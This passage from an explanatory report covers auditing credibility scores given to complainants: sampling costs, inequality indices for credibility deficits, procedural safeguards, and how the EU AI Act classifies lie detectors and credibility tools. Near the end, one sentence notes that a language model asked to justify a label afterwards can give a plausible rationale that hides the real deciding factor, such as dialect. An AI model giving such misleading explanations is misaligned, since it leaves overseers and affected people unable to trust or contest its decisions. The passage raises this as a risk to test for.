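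At the costs assumed earlier (£60 for an investigation and a £300 loss for each wrongly dismissed tenant), the sample costs £24,000, and the 1,500 wrong dismissals cost tenants £450,000. Investigating all 10,000 dismissals would cost £600,000, more than it would save tenants. But the mistakes may be concentrated in some kinds of complaint. Suppose the program scored 2,000 of the dismissals as close calls. The office checks 200 of these and finds 70 well-founded, then checks 200 of the other 8,000 and finds 20. That suggests 700 mistakes among the close calls and 800 among the rest. Investigating every close call would cost £120,000 and save tenants £210,000. Investigating the rest would cost £480,000, twice what it would save them.

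No sample of dismissals includes people who never complained. To learn about them, the office would have to survey its tenants.

### Comparing groups

It takes a much larger sample to tell whether the program treats two groups differently. If the 400 complaints are split evenly between the groups, the margin of error for the difference between their rates is 7 points. Cutting that to 3.5 points takes 1,600 complaints, 800 from each group.

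Suppose 12.5% of dismissals are wrong in one group and 17.5% in the other. An office that checks 200 dismissed complaints from each group has about a three in ten chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 800 from each, the chance is about four in five. An office that checks 400 complaints in total and reports "no significant difference" may therefore have a serious problem that its sample was too small to detect.

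Rates for small groups are even harder to estimate. A group that accounts for 5% of dismissals will contribute about 20 complaints to a random sample of 400. If three of those prove well-founded, the true share of well-founded complaints among the group's dismissals could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The office would have to sample this group more heavily, and might need to check nearly all of the group's 500 dismissals a year.

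The office also has to know who belongs to which group, but data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity or health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, makes this somewhat easier. Providers of high-risk AI systems could already use such data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems.

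### Deficits that equal error rates hide

Even if two groups have the same error rate, some people in one may fare far worse than anyone in the other. Suppose each group has 100 people who make ten well-founded complaints apiece, and the program wrongly dismisses 100 of each group's 1,000 complaints, a false dismissal rate of 10%. In the first group, everyone has one complaint dismissed. In the second, 90 people have none dismissed, while the other ten have all of theirs dismissed and cannot get the office to believe anything they report.

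*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) argues that most tests of algorithmic fairness miss such patterns because they compare groups at a single moment. In its example, a professional network promotes equally good posts by men and women at the same rate. Promotion brings attention, and attention makes the next promotion more likely, so authority can still concentrate in a few people. The housing office's reliability score had a similar feedback loop, but it kept people's scores low.

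Their framework measures an epistemic deficit as the distance between an ideal condition and the actual one. For testimonial injustice, the ideal is that the credibility *c* a speaker receives matches her reliability *r*, so

deficit = |*r* − *c*|

The same template covers other concepts in the field. For testimonial smothering, it compares what a person could have said with what she felt safe saying. Quaresmini and colleagues call a deficit an injustice only when it is systematic and structured by identity prejudice. The formula takes an absolute value, so a credibility excess of 0.3 gives the same number as a deficit of 0.3. The paper applies the formula to cases where *c* is below *r*, and an auditor should record excesses separately.

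To summarise how a good such as credibility is spread across people, the framework borrows indices that economists use for income. The Gini index is the average difference between two people's amounts, divided by twice the mean:

G = (sum of |*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*| over all pairs *i*, *j*) ÷ (2*N*² × mean)

Here *v* is each person's amount and *N* the number of people, and the sum counts every pair in both orders. The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large population has everything. The Atkinson index gives extra weight to people with little, and a number ε sets how much extra. For any ε except 1,

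A = 1 − (average of *v*^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) ÷ mean

(The paper's separate formula for ε = 1 contains a stray factor of 1/*N*, which would give five identical scores an inequality of 0.28 instead of 0.)

Suppose five tenants all deserve a credibility of 0.8, and two programs score them as follows:

| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility given | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 |
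| Average deficit | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Largest deficit | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.23 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 2 | 0 | 0.47 |

For the second program, the differences between the ten possible pairs of tenants add up to 3.4. Counting each pair in both orders makes 6.8, and dividing by 2 × 25 × 0.6 gives a Gini index of 0.23. The average deficit is the same for both programs, so only the other rows show that the second program gives one tenant almost no credibility. The Atkinson index rises from 0.08 to 0.47 as ε goes from 0.5 to 2, so an office that reports the index should say which ε it chose and why.

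The Gini index measures inequality, not unwarranted discounting. The first program's index is 0, although it underrates all five tenants. If the office investigates only complaints that score at least 0.65, no tenant gets an investigation under the first program, but three do under the second. And if the last two tenants deserved only 0.5 and 0.1, the second program's scores would all be correct, but its Gini index would still be 0.23. An office therefore needs to measure the credibility deficits as well as how evenly credibility is spread.

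The indices can also describe the opportunities that credibility brings. If the office lowers its threshold to 0.55, all five tenants get an investigation under the first program, and three still do under the second. The Gini index for the chance of an investigation is then 0 for the first program and 0.4 for the second, which is higher than the 0.23 for the second program's credibility scores.

### Estimating reliability

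Quaresmini and colleagues tested their indices only in a simulation of 100 people influencing one another's opinions on a platform. They accept that a deficit does not capture everything wrong with an epistemic injustice, and that the indices do not identify which mechanism caused it. They leave comparisons of more than two groups, and of people who belong to several disadvantaged groups, for later work. They call the validity of the proxies the central limit, since a poor proxy for reliability or credibility may hide the harm that the indices are meant to detect.

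Reliability is harder to measure than credibility. A program's credibility score may be on file, but nobody has a record of how reliable a complainant is. The honest tenant who had no camera outside her door scored 0.33 because investigators upheld only three of her ten complaints. If the office estimates her reliability from the same record, it gets 0.33 again and finds no deficit. The real deficit is 0.67, because all her complaints were true.

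Random re-examination gives the office an estimate that does not depend on its past decisions, but only for groups of complaints. Suppose the program gave 100 of the sampled complaints a 5% chance of being true, and 15 of them prove well-founded. On average, it underrated these complaints by about ten percentage points. The office still cannot tell which of the 100 people deserved more credibility, because it samples only one dismissal in 25 and will rarely re-examine enough complaints from any one person.

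### What the safeguards cost

The easiest change is to record "not investigated" and "investigated but unresolved" separately from "unfounded". The tenant without a camera had three complaints upheld and none disproved. If her score counted only settled complaints, it would be (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.8, instead of 0.33. But someone who invents events that nobody can disprove would also keep a good score. Managers may also dislike the change because their statistics would show how many complaints nobody had investigated.

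An office can also require independent evidence of bias before anyone marks a complainant as biased or vexatious. The form could block the label until the official enters that evidence. A count of earlier complaints that nobody investigated would not qualify. If officials use such labels 1,000 times a year and each check takes 20 minutes, the checks will take about 330 hours a year. The office will also investigate some complaints that do come from a grudge, which takes up the time of the people accused.

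Setting a minimum weight for every complainant keeps a bad score from becoming permanent. For example, an office could give every complaint at least a 5% chance of investigation, whatever the complainant's score. Someone who files ten complaints would then have at least a 40% chance of having one or more investigated, or 89% if the minimum were 20%. But a person who sent 1,000 invented complaints would trigger about 50 investigations with the 5% minimum, costing £3,000, or 200 with the 20% minimum, costing £12,000. An alternative is to limit how long penalties last, as Article 23 of the Digital Services Act does.

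Requiring the office to give each message a minimum weight as evidence would be riskier than guaranteeing a chance of investigation. If the office had to treat every message as at least 1.5 times as likely when the complaint is true as when it is false, ten copies of the same message would raise the probability of a wrong from 20% to 94%. The requirement would also create credibility excesses at the expense of the people accused. Guaranteeing a chance of investigation avoids this because it commits the office to looking into complaints, not to believing them.

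Grouping complaints by the event they report, instead of by who sent them, would have helped in the Horizon case, but it can also spread a mistake. If an engineer finds a broken boiler in one cold flat, the office may close all 40 complaints in the group, even though the other 39 have another cause. The office can prevent this by using the size of a group to trigger an inquiry but deciding each complaint separately, though this saves less time than deciding them together. Staff also have to check whether the complainants noticed the problem independently or copied one another.

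Finally, the office can tell people why it discounted what they said. If a tenant learns that the office rejected her complaint because the lock's log showed no opening, she can reply that the caretaker used a metal key. Without the reason, she can only repeat herself, and the office may take the repetition as a sign of obsession. Writing reasons and reading replies takes time, and some people will use the reasons to write more convincing lies. That risk is greatest when the reason concerns wording, which a liar can change more easily than a lock's log. For example, anyone who learned that VeriPol rated reports containing "pocketknife" as more credible could add the word.

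The reason given for a label also has to be the actual reason. If the office asks a language model to explain a label afterwards, the model can give a plausible explanation based on the evidence even when dialect was the deciding factor. The office could test an explanation by removing the feature it cites and checking whether the label changes.

### Lie detectors and credibility tools under the EU AI Act

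The AI Act allows police to use AI lie detectors where other law permits, but classes them as high-risk, so they must meet requirements that include accuracy and human oversight. AI that evaluates the reliability of evidence in criminal cases is also classed as high-risk. Similar rules cover lie detectors at borders and in asylum and visa procedures, and AI that helps officials examine applications.

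These rules do not apply until 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed them in a 2026 amendment, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new date is fixed and does not depend on the remaining standards. Systems already in use before the rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a credibility tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design therefore has more than two and a half years to comply.

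The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which tools the rules cover. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the software vendor Secure Privacy. The draft defines lie detectors as systems that judge truthfulness from physical responses such as heart rate, and its examples of similar tools include those that analyse voice stress, eye movements or facial expressions. Tools for evaluating evidence include those that assess a witness's credibility from the consistency of her statements or the accuracy of what she said in past cases. This last category would cover a police version of the complainant scores described earlier, but only during an open criminal investigation or prosecution.

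VeriPol would be hard to classify under the draft. It estimated truthfulness from the wording of a written report, without physical signals, so it does not clearly fit the draft's description of a lie detector. It did assess the reliability of a statement, but police could run it before deciding whether there was a robbery to investigate. If that counts as before the investigation opened, the rule on evidence could fail to cover a similar program when it does the complainant most harm.

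The draft is clearer about asylum. Software that infers a person's likely region of origin from recorded speech, as the German dialect program does, is high-risk when officials use the result to decide on an application. So is software that looks for credibility-related discrepancies with an applicant's earlier statements. The rules also cover AI that helps examine complaints about these decisions, including complaints of unfair procedure, but not AI that helps examine complaints about general service quality. An authority cannot avoid the high-risk classification merely by having a person make the final decision, which matters because the Spanish police and the German government have both stressed that their software only assists officials.

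Police software that groups similar crime reports by event without judging their reliability is not in the high-risk class, so these obligations don't apply to it. Most ordinary complaint handling also seems to fall outside the class, because the Act's exhaustive list of high-risk uses does not include sorting complaints to a landlord, bank or shop. A housing office's program might still be covered if it helped decide something on the list, such as eligibility for essential public benefits.

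Some weaker protections already apply. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer service line that routes calls by analysing callers' tone of voice. The EU AI Act has also banned emotion recognition at work and in education since February 2025, with limited exceptions. The European Commission describes emotion recognition as working from biometric cues, so a program that marked down a written complaint for angry wording would probably not count, and the disclosure rule would then not require the office to tell the complainant.
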